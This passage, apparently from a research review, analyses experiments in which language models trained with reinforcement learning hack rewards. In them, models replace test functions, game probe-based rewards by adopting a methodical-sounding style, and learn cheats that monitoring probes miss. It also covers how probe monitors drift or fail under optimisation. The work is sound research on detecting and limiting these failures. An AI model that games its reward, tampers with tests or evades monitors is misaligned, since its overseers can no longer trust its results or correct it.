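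$$\frac{g\,r_i - g\,\bar r}{g\,\operatorname{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

If every rollout of a prompt had the same score, the method would leave the advantages unchanged, and Phi-4-mini should have kept cheating almost every time. Its cheating rate fell to 24.9%, so the score must have differed between rollouts of the same prompt. The researchers also compare the distributions of direction scores for cheating and honest rollouts, which makes most sense if each rollout has its own score. They most likely computed the score at the last token of the whole sequence, prompt and response together. A reimplementation should compute it at a position inside the response.

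Activations on the prompt do carry information about cheating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports that swapping prompt activations between models can transfer or reduce reward hacking. It also describes a penalty that keeps a policy's predictions on the prompt's tokens close to those of the original model. This penalty held the rate of hacking below 3% on three tasks where standard training produced rates of up to 100%. A reading taken at the prompt might therefore show that the current policy is inclined to cheat on a problem, but it can't show which of 16 attempts cheated, and GRPO requires that information.

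### Did the direction add anything?

As a check that doesn't depend on the direction, the researchers measured coding accuracy with the loophole closed, so that cheating could not inflate it. Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of problems after untreated training, 12.0% after training with the multiplicative discount, and 15.2% after training without the loophole. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 1.9%, 5.1% and 6.8%. The discounted policies had learned to program, and hadn't merely found a way to cheat that kept the shortcut score low.

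The discount did almost no harm in an environment without the loophole, where Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems with it and 15.2% without it. This matters because a developer usually doesn't know in advance whether an environment has a loophole.

However, a simpler detector might have worked equally well, because a response that defines its own `run_tests()` and prints a success message is easy to spot in the text. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* makes this point with a half-billion-parameter model trained on synthetic mathematics with a planted loophole. A probe detected the hacks almost perfectly, but a short text search also caught them, because the model was just copying a value from the prompt.

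Unlike a text search, the shortcut direction could in principle catch a cheat that nobody had thought to search for, because its 80 pairs describe gaming a measure in general. The experiment doesn't test this, since the environment has a single known loophole and the researchers picked the direction after seeing which of the three directions tracked the cheating best.

Their evaluation also does not show whether the direction still tracks cheating in the models trained against it. Phi-4-mini still cheated in about a quarter of its responses. The direction may always have missed these cases, or the policy may have moved to a style of cheating that scores lower. Scoring cheats from early and late in training with both the original and the current weights, as in the sycophancy audit, would help show which happened.

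### Steering the policy during rollouts

The second row of the table above comes from a different use of the same vector. The researchers suppressed the shortcut direction in the policy's activations while it generated rollouts, and scored the text in the usual way. Cheating became less common than without intervention but remained the usual outcome. They attribute this to the suppression not being part of the gradient update, so training can still change the weights to produce cheating without relying on the blocked direction.

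The reward probably contributed as well. Steering made cheating less frequent, but every successful cheat still received the full reward of 3.5, along with the large advantage that GRPO gives to a rare success.

Steered rollouts work better when they add responses worth rewarding. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, steered the policy with a different strength for each rollout in a group, for example −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3 times a vector for the desired behaviour. The reward was

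$$r = r_0 + \alpha\,\beta$$

where $r_0$ is the task reward, such as 1 for a correct answer, $\beta$ is the steering strength used for that rollout, and $\alpha$ sets how much the behaviour counts. The update then makes the well-rewarded responses more likely from the policy without steering.

The training procedure sets $\beta$ before the policy writes anything, and the reward doesn't measure the response's activations, so the policy can't raise the $\beta$ term by choosing different words. However, if all five answers are correct, their advantages are about −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41, whatever the value of $\alpha$ and whether or not the more strongly steered answers show more of the desired behaviour. Training therefore reinforces any side effect of the vector that doesn't make answers wrong, along with the intended trait.

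One of the *VSPO* tests resembles the sycophancy experiment. It measures whether a model can reach the right answer when the user's message pushes it towards a wrong one. Qwen3-4B was right 23.6% of the time before training and 64.2% after. Many ordinary groups of responses contained no correct answer, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. Steering towards independent reasoning made a group more likely to contain at least one. The vector also can't distort how accuracy is measured.

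Suppressing the shortcut direction has to prevent nearly every instance of the exploit, because the reward reinforces any that remain. Steering meant to help training only has to produce a good response occasionally, because the reward reinforces that too.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their vector for expert-style explanations kept working as the weights changed. They applied the same vector to checkpoints from successive stages of training, and the steered answers became steadily more expert. The shortcut direction needs this kind of check, but the test doesn't quite isolate the vector's effect. The policy was learning to write expert explanations anyway, so the scores could have risen even if the vector had become less effective. A better measure would be the difference between steered and unsteered answers at each checkpoint.

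A developer can avoid optimisation against the vector altogether by steering only after training. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, did this with Qwen3.5-27B on programming tasks whose tests a model can pass only by cheating. They limited how far each activation could go along a cheating direction $v$ of length one:

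$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\ h \cdot v - \tau)\,v$$

The method changes nothing below the threshold $\tau$, so it is the steering counterpart of a one-sided penalty. It reduced cheating significantly without a comparable loss of capability. The weights stay fixed, so the model can't learn to get around the limit.

Meek and colleagues also found that the vector for passages where the model decided to cheat had a cosine similarity of 0.35 with the vector for passages where it explicitly declined. Both kinds of passage tend to come when the model is about to act, and the vectors seem to share that feature. The researchers therefore used the difference between the two vectors as the direction for training. Penalising the first vector alone might have discouraged the model from declining to cheat, or from finishing its work at all.

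### Why the two results differ

| | Sycophancy experiment | Coding experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy did wrong | Deferred to the user in its explanations | Replaced the tests |
| What that earned before the penalty | Nothing | 3.5, as much as a correct solution |
| Effect of a very low projection | Unlimited extra reward | No bonus |
| Reward for the real task | Correct letter, which the policy couldn't fake | Passing tests, which it could replace |
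| Behaviour measured by | The judge that was also in the reward, and correct answers | Rate of cheating, and accuracy with the loophole closed |

The unlimited bonus is the most obvious difference, but whether the behaviour earned reward, shown in the second row of the table, may matter as much. Cheating in the coding environment earned reward, and a discount that cancelled the gain left honest work as the best way to earn it. The direction only had to score cheats higher than honest attempts at the same problem. Deference earned nothing to begin with, and rewarding correct answers already discouraged it, lowering the judge's score by 2.97 without any penalty for sycophancy. The direction therefore had less to correct, and the policy could earn plenty of reward by moving along it in ways unrelated to deference.

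The two directions also differed before they were trained against. Shortcut scores rose as models trained without the penalty learned to cheat, but the sycophancy projection moved the wrong way when deference fell. A developer can check this with one training run that leaves the direction out of the reward, by seeing whether the projection follows the behaviour. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that the projection will still follow the behaviour once the direction is in the reward, but the sycophancy vector would have failed it on this task despite its strong result in the steering test.

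The measurements aren't equally reliable either. The sycophancy experiment relied mainly on ratings from GPT-4.1-mini, which were also part of the reward. If the policy had learned to exploit that judge's scoring, the score would have improved whether or not the explanations had. The score barely changed in this run, so the problem didn't arise, but the same possibility casts some doubt on the improvement in the judge-only runs. A second judge that wasn't part of the reward would have made those runs easier to interpret.

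The scale of the penalty and the quality of the direction both changed between the two experiments, so the failure can't be attributed to either alone. Repeating the sycophancy run with the one-sided penalty, several seeds and an independent judge would separate their effects. If deference then fell further than it does with the judge's penalty alone, the unlimited bonus was the main problem. If the projection fell but deference still didn't, the vector was measuring something else on this task, and no choice of weights would have made it a useful reward.

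## What happened when a probe's score was the reward?

The sycophancy vector failed partly because it didn't track the behaviour on the training task. A probe should track the rewarded quality better, since its developer fits it to labelled examples of that quality. Two studies from 2026 trained policies on probe scores. In one, training on a probe that recognised correct arithmetic almost perfectly ruined the model. In the other, a larger model trained on less accurate probes learned to correct its own false statements.

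### A probe for correct arithmetic

Yeung and Ramaswamy trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown puzzles. Each puzzle gives three or four whole numbers and a target, and the model has to reach the target with an equation that uses every number exactly once. A program gives 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one and 0 for anything else, so the researchers always knew how well the model was really doing.

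They fitted the probe to solutions from a version of the model already trained for 100 steps with the program's score as the reward. The new reward was the probability the probe assigned to a solution being correct. The program kept checking the answers, but its results no longer affected training.

Run A continued from the model that had supplied the probe's examples. Run B started from an earlier version, which had only learned to imitate example solutions. Each lasted 100 steps. The table shows the average scores from the probe and the checking program.

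| Step | Run A, probe | Run A, program | Run B, probe | Run B, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.471 | 0.298 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.863 | 0.190 |
| 30 | 0.553 | 0.525 | 0.925 | 0.207 |
| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 | 0.957 | 0.215 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 | 0.990 | 0.203 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 | 0.990 | 0.166 |

In run A, the program's score rose by only one point in the first 20 steps, so even a developer who stopped at the best moment would have gained almost nothing. Run B produced no gain at any point. The program's score fell 11 points in the first 20 steps, while the probe's score nearly doubled.

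The final models did worse on held-out puzzles than the table suggests. Run A's first answers were right 23.6% of the time, down from 55.0% for its starting model. Run B's accuracy fell from 29.0% to 7.3%. The training log probably records the program's average score, which includes 0.1 for each readable wrong answer. If every wrong answer was readable, the final scores of 0.321 and 0.166 would correspond to accuracies of 24.6% and 7.3%, very close to the held-out results.

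The training method was RLOO, which compares each of $G$ rollouts with the average of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Unlike GRPO, the training method doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the training signal fades once every rollout scores about 0.99. Run B still got worse after that. Between steps 60 and 99, the probe's score stayed at 0.990 while the program's score fell from 0.203 to 0.166.

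### A reward that came before the answer

The probe read the activation at the token that closes the model's reasoning. The final equation comes after that token, so it could not affect the probe's score. Two rollouts with the same reasoning therefore received the same reward, even if one ended with a correct equation and the other with a wrong one.

On average, such a reward has no effect on the probabilities of the answer tokens, for the same reason that subtracting a constant baseline has none. The policy could raise its reward only by changing its reasoning, and a mistake in the last step, from reasoning to answer, didn't lower the reward. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that reasons its way to a correct equation will usually copy it out.

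Yeung and Ramaswamy took the activations from a reference copy of the model, which they replaced with the latest checkpoint in each round of training. The copy was a live scorer with a delay, so changes in its weights, as well as changes in the text, could have affected the reward. Scoring the final solutions with the original weights would have shown how much of the rise in reward came from the text, but they did not do this.

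### The style of a correct solution

The text did change a great deal. The researchers measured this by counting seven kinds of phrase in each solution's reasoning, such as "let me", "step by step", numbered steps and claims to have verified the result. They compared 8,000 solutions from run B's final model with 8,000 from the model that supplied the probe's examples.

In the older model's solutions, the count correlated with correctness at 0.32, so a probe fitted to them could get part of its accuracy from style. Run B's policy then used the style in all its solutions. The average count rose from 2.0 to 4.3, and the share of solutions with at least three of the seven kinds rose from 15% to 100%. The count's correlation with correctness fell to 0.03.

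In one of run B's puzzles, the model had to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68. It answered $(62 - 58) \times (89 - 68)$, which is 84. It had found the right two differences, 4 and 21, but multiplied them instead of adding them.

The policy ended up writing in a style that was rare among both the correct and the wrong solutions in the probe's training data, so the probe's scores on that text were largely extrapolation. The researchers' figures show that 12.5% of the older model's wrong solutions contained at least three of the phrases, and imply that only about 17% of its correct solutions did. The probe therefore had some examples of wrong solutions in this style, although the researchers write that it had none.

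This explanation has two gaps. The analysis compares run B with the model trained on the program's score, but run B started from the earlier version, and the researchers don't report that version's use of these phrases. They also didn't test whether adding the phrases to a wrong solution, or removing them, changed the probe's score. Given the policy's behaviour, the phrases probably raised the score, but other changes in the text could have contributed. Run A still reached 0.99, although it ended up writing many answers per puzzle, whereas run B committed to one.

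*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) makes the explanation more plausible. It tracks sparse autoencoder features while a model trains on mathematics with ordinary rewards. The features that strengthened along with the reward mostly responded to paragraph breaks, Markdown and the boundaries between reasoning steps. In one test on unseen problems, accuracy rose by 13 points when the answer had to be in the required format, but by only 3 under lenient marking. So even a sound reward strengthens style along with mathematical ability, and a probe fitted afterwards will pick up both together.

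### Did the probe's direction begin to control the model?

Before the runs that used the probe's score as the reward, adding the probe's direction to the model's activations had no more effect on accuracy than adding a random direction. Yeung and Ramaswamy repeated the test on run A's final model. They let it finish its reasoning, added a vector at the closing token and had it write the answer. A strength of 1 means the added vector was as long as an average activation at that point. The table gives the share of correct answers from about 97 partly finished solutions in each condition.

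| Strength | Before, probe direction | Before, random | After, probe direction | After, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.567 | 0.639 | 0.253 | 0.211 |
| 1.0 | 0.598 | 0.577 | 0.253 | 0.170 |
| 2.0 | 0.515 | 0.546 | 0.175 | 0.227 |

At strength 1, the probe direction beat the random one by 0.083 after training. Before training, the differences had ranged from −0.072 to +0.021. The researchers concluded that optimisation had given the direction some control over the model's answers.

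There are too few data to support that conclusion. With about 97 solutions per condition, the standard error of the difference is near 0.06, which gives a 95% interval of about −0.03 to +0.20. The range from before training is a poor basis for comparison because it consists of only three noisy measurements, one of which was almost as far from zero as the new result. At strength 2, the difference changed sign, with the random direction doing better by 0.052.

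Also, most of the 0.083 difference came from the random direction lowering accuracy. Without steering, this model was right 23.7% of the time. The probe direction raised that to 25.3%, and the random direction lowered it to 17.0%. The researchers' control suggests that the random result was unusually low. They steered the same model along another direction that predicts correctness but had not been part of the reward, and it did no better than random. In that test the random condition at strength 1 scored 25.8%, and compared with that figure, the probe direction would have had no effect.

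The control rules out large effects from the other direction, but it doesn't support the main claim. The test may also be insensitive, because the equation is usually in the text by the time the model finishes its reasoning, and later tokens can copy it even if one activation is changed. Testing several hundred solutions with several random directions would give a usable answer.

### Goodfire's probes for false statements

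*Features as Rewards*, by Aaditya Prasad, Connor Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, reports a much better outcome with Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result because it sells interpretability tools, and its web summary of the paper advertises its model-design platform.

The task was to reduce hallucination in long factual answers. An answer in the study contains about 64 claims that someone could check, and checking them with web search is slow and expensive. Goodfire therefore paid for the checking once. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with access to web search, labelled about 5 million claims, and Goodfire trained probes to predict its labels from Gemma's activations. Two probes find and assess the claims:

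1. A localisation probe marks which words form a claim.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false, and flags it at 0.7 or above.

The policy then reads the flagged claim in a separate context and writes a short note confirming, retracting or correcting it. For instance, when an answer credited Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles, the trained policy wrote that he had won 7.

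Two further probes supply the reward. One estimates the probability $p_c$ that a correction is right, and the other the probability $p_r$ that a retraction withdraws the actual error. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the notes and provides the activations. In outline, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{correct}} = \operatorname{clip}(p_c,\ 0.1,\ 0.95) \qquad r_{\text{retract}} = 0.65\,\operatorname{clip}(p_r - \lambda,\ 0.1,\ 0.95)$$

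where clip keeps a number within the stated limits. Retractions earn less because they are easier. The term $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises whenever more than 40% of the notes are retractions, which makes retracting less attractive still.

The frozen Gemma also acts as a judge. It gives an unreadable note −0.2, and gives 0 to a note that is vague, mentions the training set-up or does something other than what the policy announced. A correction that passes these checks but isn't specific enough can get at most 0.65. The probe's score therefore counts only if a note meets several other conditions.

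Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800. Goodfire estimates that Gemini's web searches alone would have cost $344,000.

### Where the 58% comes from

The 58% reduction in hallucinations that Goodfire reports is the combined effect of the trained policy and probes that keep checking its answers. The company's appendix lets readers follow the number of false claims per answer from step to step, averaged over three random seeds.

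| Arrangement | False claims per answer | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy alone | 15.8 | 10 |
| Notes inserted while the policy writes | 9.6 | 35 |
| Counting false claims that the notes put right, less true ones they spoil | 7.4 | 13 |

Someone who used the trained policy without the probes would get the 10-point improvement. Even that is a little surprising, because training rewarded only the notes, not the original answers. Learning to write better corrections seems to have made the policy somewhat more careful in general. Its answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so it was not simply saying less.

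The largest part of the drop comes from inserting each note into the answer before the policy continues. Once a correction is in its context, the policy makes fewer false claims. It also makes fewer claims altogether, about 59 per answer, which accounts for a small share of the drop.

Much of the reduction in hallucinations didn't require any training. When the original Gemma wrote the notes and the same probes chose the claims, hallucinations fell by about 31%. Under the same conditions, the trained policy reduced them by 57%, or by 58% when the reward probes picked the best of 32 notes. Training on the probe rewards therefore added about 26 percentage points.

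The final step in the table counts a retraction as a success. The monitoring probes caught 56% of the remaining false claims. Of the claims caught, the notes correctly replaced 22%, correctly retracted 36%, and handled 42% badly. A reader therefore often learns only that a statement is doubtful.

### Did the policy game Goodfire's probes?

Gemini's grades improved along with the reward, which is the main evidence that the policy didn't learn to exploit the probe. The share of notes on false claims that succeeded rose from 17% before training to 52% after 360 steps. By contrast, the policy hallucinated more in an earlier version of the project that used the same model's written grades as the reward.

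Goodfire also tested whether the probes still worked on the trained policy. The monitoring probes, which did not contribute to the reward, had caught 62% of false claims in the original model's answers. When run on the trained policy's own activations, they caught 61% in ordinary answers and 56% in answers with inserted notes. Between 85% and 88% of the claims they flagged were false.

Goodfire had the policy write 32 notes per claim and used the reward probes to select one. The selected notes succeeded about 55% of the time, whether the probes were run on the activations of the original model or of the trained policy. This is good evidence that changes in the weights had not made the probes less reliable, but weak evidence about whether the policy gamed the probes by writing misleading notes, because such notes would raise the scores equally on either model's activations.

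Another comparison in the appendix bears more directly on that. With the untrained model, choosing from 32 notes instead of taking the first raised the success rate by 14 points, from 17% to 31%. With the trained policy, it added only 3 points, from 52% to 55%. The trained policy's notes may have become more alike, leaving less to choose from. The probes may also have become worse at telling its good notes from its bad ones, as they would if the policy had begun to exploit them. Reporting the reward probes' AUC on the trained policy's notes would help distinguish these explanations.

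Other studies show that such stability is hard to interpret. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe fixed on the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during GRPO on a coding reward that didn't involve the probe, so a decline needn't mean gaming. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a fixed probe still ranked problems well after training, with an AUC of at least 0.92 in ten runs that had gone wrong, but its scores had shifted so far that its original cut-off put the average problem from each class on the same side. When Fel and colleagues used a frozen copy for their harmfulness reward, the size of Llama's activations stayed within 3% of the original, yet longer training produced the moralising answers described earlier.

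### Side effects of the reward

At first, the policy mostly retracted false claims, which was easier than correcting them. After 60 steps, 50% of its notes on false claims were good retractions and fewer than 3% were good corrections. The rising $\lambda$ then made retractions less rewarding, and by step 360 the proportions were 36% and 17%. The overall success rate was about the same at both points, so the later training mainly replaced retractions with corrections. Without the rising $\lambda$, the probes would probably have produced a policy that retracted nearly everything.

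A second effect remained. The trained policy almost never stood by true claims that the monitoring probes had flagged by mistake, which happens about once per answer. A good policy should stand by these claims, and the original Gemma did so 37% of the time. Standing by a claim earned no reward, which explains the drop. Goodfire had also trained the reward probes only on notes about false claims, so a fluent retraction of a true claim could still score well. The 58% figure accounts for this damage, but a wrong correction of a true statement still misleads the user who reads it.

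The notes also became formulaic. In nearly all the corrections Goodfire prints, the trained policy starts with "actually, let me check that" and then denies that something exists. Sometimes it does so wrongly. After giving false details about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a well-known American tax case, it wrote that the case didn't seem to exist, which Gemini marked as a failure. Goodfire doesn't test whether the opening phrase raises the probes' scores, so the phrase could be the start of the habit that ruined the arithmetic model, or it could be harmless.

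Training mostly preserved general quality. Gemini rated the trained policy's answers better in 50.9% of comparisons, and most benchmark scores barely changed, although MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. In about 3% of answers with inserted notes, a bad note disrupted the rest of the text.

All of this depends heavily on Gemini, which labelled the probes' training data and graded the results. If Gemini makes systematic mistakes, the probes will have learned them, and a policy that exploits those mistakes will look successful. Goodfire's staff checked more than 500 examples by hand but don't report how often they agreed with Gemini. Grades from people, or from a model that had no part in the labelling, would make the result much more convincing.

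### Rewards from sparse features

A developer can compute a reward from a few recognisable sparse autoencoder features instead of fitting a probe. Two small experiments have tried this.

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested features from Octo, a model that controls a robot arm, in simulation. In a small pilot, the features were associated with success. The researchers then generated several movements at each point and chose the one with the highest feature score, without training the model. The chosen movements scored much higher than random ones, but the robot completed its task in only one of four episodes. Octo completed all four without this selection. Choosing movements at random, or by randomly selected features, also succeeded in one of four episodes.

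Four episodes are too few to tell a useless reward from a mildly useful one. But they show that a score can be easy to raise without visible benefit, even before a policy has learned anything from it.

*Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, a page published with a sparse autoencoder for a 4-billion-parameter model, describes the other experiment. The developer built a score from ten features that were stronger in right answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and ten that were stronger in wrong answers. On 100 other problems, the score had a rank correlation of 0.54 with correctness. A plain difference of averages from another layer had a correlation of 0.51.

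The developer then trained three policies for 100 steps of GRPO. One was rewarded only for correct answers, and the other two also received a score from either the sparse features or the plain direction, with a weight of 0.1. All three started at 64%. The policy rewarded only for correct answers reached 74%, the one with the sparse features reached 76%, and the one with the plain direction reached 65%.

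The gap between 74% and 76% is two questions out of 100, which is too small to show a difference. The plain direction's poor result is more interesting, though it could be partly luck because each reward had only one run. The developer thinks the plain direction mixes correctness with length and style, and that sparse features avoid this. But the two scores also came from different layers and had different scales, which could explain the result too.

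The way GRPO normalizes rewards could make even a small weight on the added score harmful. When all four rollouts in a group were right, or all four were wrong, their rewards differed only in the added score. Standard GRPO divides those differences by the group's standard deviation, which cancels out the weight. A developer who wants a weight of 0.1 to stay small could leave such groups out or skip the division.

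A longer run rewarded the sparse features at every token. Accuracy on 500 problems rose from 64% to 83%, which the page presents as a breakthrough over the earlier 76%. However, there was no comparison run with the same settings and no feature reward, so the gain can't be credited to the features. The model also answered in a bare question-and-answer format. In the usual chat format, the untrained model had already scored 88% on 50 problems and 89% on 100. Much of the improvement may therefore have been the model getting used to the format, which fits the finding about formatting in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*

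The developer also tested for cheating with 50 prompts that invited it. The number of cheating answers rose from two to four, too few to draw a conclusion.

### What could explain the split?

The arithmetic probe had an AUC of 0.98 but produced a worse policy than Goodfire's reward probes, which had an AUC of 0.88. Probe accuracy therefore does not explain the difference in policies.

The training data are a more plausible explanation. Goodfire trained its correction probe on about 489,000 graded notes, 73% of which were failed corrections. With hundreds of thousands of examples that sounded like corrections but were wrong, the style of a correction should have been a poor guide to its quality. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained their probe on far fewer examples, from solutions in which a certain style was correlated with being right. They suggest rewriting right and wrong solutions in the same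 neutral prose before fitting the probe. Nobody has tried this yet, and the resulting probe might be less accurate, but the change addresses the exploit they found.

The rewards also measured different things. Goodfire's probes read the whole note, including the replacement fact, while the arithmetic probe read only what came before the answer. Goodfire's judge could reject a note however highly the probe scored it, whereas the arithmetic probe's score was the entire reward. The same arithmetic probe caused no such collapse when its score was multiplied by the checking program's. The property being detected may also matter, since training against deception detectors can teach a policy to evade them.

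Honest improvement was much easier in Goodfire's task. The original Gemma retracted only 13% of the false claims it was asked about, but 69% of its retractions were already good, so the policy could earn a lot of reward by retracting more often. A half-billion-parameter model has to get better at arithmetic, which is harder than sounding methodical. Still, run B had room to improve honestly, since training on the program's score had taken the same starting model from 29% to 55% in 100 steps. With the probe as the reward, the model learned to sound methodical before it got better at arithmetic.

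Model size could matter if larger models represent truth more separately from style, but there is little evidence for this. Yeung and Ramaswamy found that a probe worked almost as well on a model three times as large, with an AUC of 0.974, but they did not use it as a reward. Fel and colleagues saw their frozen scorer fail with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so a few billion parameters are evidently not enough to prevent failure.

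The arithmetic runs were shorter than Goodfire's, so longer training cannot explain why they failed. They took 100 steps with batches of 128, while Goodfire's run took 360 steps with batches of 32,768. But the arithmetic runs used a learning rate ten times as high and a KL penalty one twentieth as strong, so their policies may have moved further from their starting point despite taking fewer steps. More optimisation could still change Goodfire's result, as Goodfire says. Its policy's rate of good corrections was still rising when the experiment ended at step 360, so we don't know whether the rate would later have fallen.

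Some of these explanations would be cheap to test, since the two arithmetic runs and their evaluation cost about $185. Repeating the runs with the probe reading the activation after the final equation would show how much the early reading contributed. Repeating them with a probe fitted to plain rewritten solutions would show how much style contributed. For Goodfire's set-up, the informative experiment would be to remove the judge and the adjustment for retractions, train well past step 360, and use a grader that the probes never learned from.

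## Which ways of using a direction in training limit exploitation?

The arithmetic probe ruined two policies when it was the only reward, but it did not do so when training still used the checking program. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained two more policies on the same Countdown puzzles for 100 steps each, starting from the model that had only learned to imitate example solutions. They also derived a third design but did not run it.

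### Multiplying the probe's score by the program's

The first design uses the product of the two scores as the reward:

$$r = c \cdot p$$

Here $c$ is the program's score and $p$ is the probe's. The program gives a wrong answer at most 0.1, so the product can't exceed 0.1, however high the probe's score.

The policy did not collapse. On 500 puzzles with 16 responses each, its first answers were right 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% after ordinary training on the program's score. That gain is not statistically significant. Treating all 8,000 responses as independent gives $z \approx 3.6$, but this overstates the evidence because responses to the same puzzle tend to succeed or fail together. With one response per puzzle, the researchers report a p-value of about 0.18. This appears to be one-sided, since a gap of 2.8 points on 500 puzzles gives $z \approx 0.9$ and a two-sided p-value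 of about 0.37. A better test would average the 16 responses to each puzzle and compare the policies puzzle by puzzle, though it still wouldn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

The effect of capping the reward for wrong answers also depends on the training method. Yeung and Ramaswamy used RLOO, which keeps small differences in reward small. Suppose GRPO samples four wrong answers to a hard puzzle, and the probe gives them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their rewards are 0.02 to 0.08, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if the probe were the whole reward. The program would therefore offer no protection against exploitation of the probe on puzzles that the policy never solves. Giving every wrong answer a reward of 0 would fix this, because a group of wrong answers would then produce no update.

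### Using the probe to select rollouts

In the second design, the policy writes eight solutions to each puzzle, and training uses only the four that the probe scores highest. The other four get an advantage of zero. The reward for the top four is still the program's score.

When the probe filters solutions and a program scores the rest, a wrong solution that the probe scores highly stays in the group, where the program gives it a low score and training makes it less likely. A correct solution in a style that the probe scores low is removed, so training never reinforces it. The policy may therefore drift towards styles that the probe scores highly, but training doesn't reward wrong solutions in those styles.

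First-answer accuracy was 59.8%, 1.5 points above ordinary training, which again is not significant. The evaluated models often wrote several answers in a row, and the number of answer blocks per response changed much more than accuracy did, falling from 1.83 to 0.91. Yeung and Ramaswamy call this effect robust and say it occurs because the probe selects solutions that commit early to a right answer.

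The paper's appendix makes that explanation doubtful. According to the appendix, the training sampler cut each rollout off after its first answer, so every training rollout had exactly one. If the selection run used the same sampler, its rollouts didn't differ in their number of answers, and the probe couldn't have selected on that number. The extra answers are attributed there to a mismatch in how the evaluation software recognised the end of a response. An average of 0.91 also means that at least 9% of responses contained no answer block. Selection evidently changed the policy, but it isn't clear that the change was an improvement.

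### Using the probe as a baseline

The third design replaces RLOO's usual baseline, the average reward of the other rollouts, with the average of their probe scores:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} p_j$$

The reward $r_i$ is still the program's score. The other rollouts' probe scores don't depend on the text of rollout $i$, so, like a constant baseline, they add nothing to the update on average. The expected gradient is therefore the same as it would be with the program's score alone, even if the probe is badly wrong.

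Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote code for using the probe's score as a baseline but never compared it with ordinary training. A baseline is meant to reduce noise, and there is probably little room for improvement here because the program has already scored the same rollouts. A bad probe could add noise. If a policy is right 30% of the time and the probe gives every solution 0.99, correct solutions get an advantage of 0.01 and wrong ones get −0.99. The average squared advantage is then 0.69, compared with 0.21 for a baseline of 0.3. Training would still push the policy in the right direction on average, but less steadily.

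### Is "gradient access" what matters?

Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude from these designs that, in general, the less "gradient access" a policy has to a probe, the safer the result. Their ranking, from least safe to safest, is the probe as sole reward, the product, selection, and the baseline.

The name is misleading. RLOO treats each reward as a plain number, so no gradient passes through the probe in any of the four designs. The designs differ in how much the probe's score determines which rollouts become more likely.

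The results also don't establish the ranking. They don't distinguish the product and selection runs from ordinary training or from each other, and there are no results for the baseline. One design failed badly and two didn't, but both of those kept the checking program, which may have protected them regardless of the probe's influence. A series of runs on a weighted sum of the two scores, with the probe's weight rising from 0 to 1, would show how much influence from the probe causes harm.

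Whether gradients flow through a probe during training affects whether the probe still works afterwards. When Fel and colleagues trained models not to cheat on coding tasks, letting gradients flow through the probe's score badly degraded the original probe, even though the cheating stopped. Across their experiments, the original probe stayed largely reliable when no gradient flowed through it.

Blocking the gradient doesn't always prevent exploitation. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with the `run_tests()` loophole, using ten random seeds per condition. A probe scored the current policy's activations, and responses it flagged lost reward. No gradient passed through the probe, and training included a KL penalty. The policy first learned to cheat in ways that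 the probe had missed from the start. Later, the probe also gave the same text a lower score when applied to the trained model's activations instead of the original model's, by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This drift was presumably a side effect of changes in what the policy wrote, since GRPO can't reward it directly. Learning to cheat does not always cause it, though. When Wong and colleagues dropped flagged rollouts instead of penalising them, some policies still learned to cheat, but the probe's readings did not drift.

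### Too little influence can fail too

Wong and colleagues also varied how strongly the monitor affected training, which is a nearly direct test of the principle. They applied a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, applied a fixed penalty above a threshold, or dropped flagged rollouts. They also varied the penalty's weight and the threshold. For each set-up, they measured the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps, before cheating became common.

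A larger share for the monitor was weakly correlated with more drift in the probe's readings ($r = -0.24$, about 6% of the variation) and much more strongly correlated with less cheating ($r = -0.65$). Light or infrequent penalties didn't prevent cheating at all, because the policy could incur them and keep cheating. So giving the monitor less influence may protect it but fail to stop the cheating.

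A different failure occurred when the penalty was too large. With a proportional penalty set at twice the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs ended with policies that wrote almost only wrong solutions. Unlike the sycophancy penalty described earlier, this penalty was bounded, because the probe's score can't exceed 1. A bound therefore isn't enough if a policy's maximum gain from the monitor is still large compared with its possible gain from the task. Advantage Modification avoided this by only ever reducing the task reward.

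Dropping flagged rollouts has its own weakness, because it can strengthen the cheats that the monitor misses. Suppose that 4 of 16 rollouts cheat and earn the full reward, while the other 12 fail without cheating. In GRPO, each cheat has an advantage of 1.73. If the monitor catches three and training drops them before normalising, the remaining cheat is one of 13 rollouts and its advantage doubles to 3.46. The total push towards cheating halves, but all of it now favours the kind of cheat that the monitor misses. This fits what Wong and colleagues observed with probes. With their judge models, dropping rollouts had no benefit over penalties.

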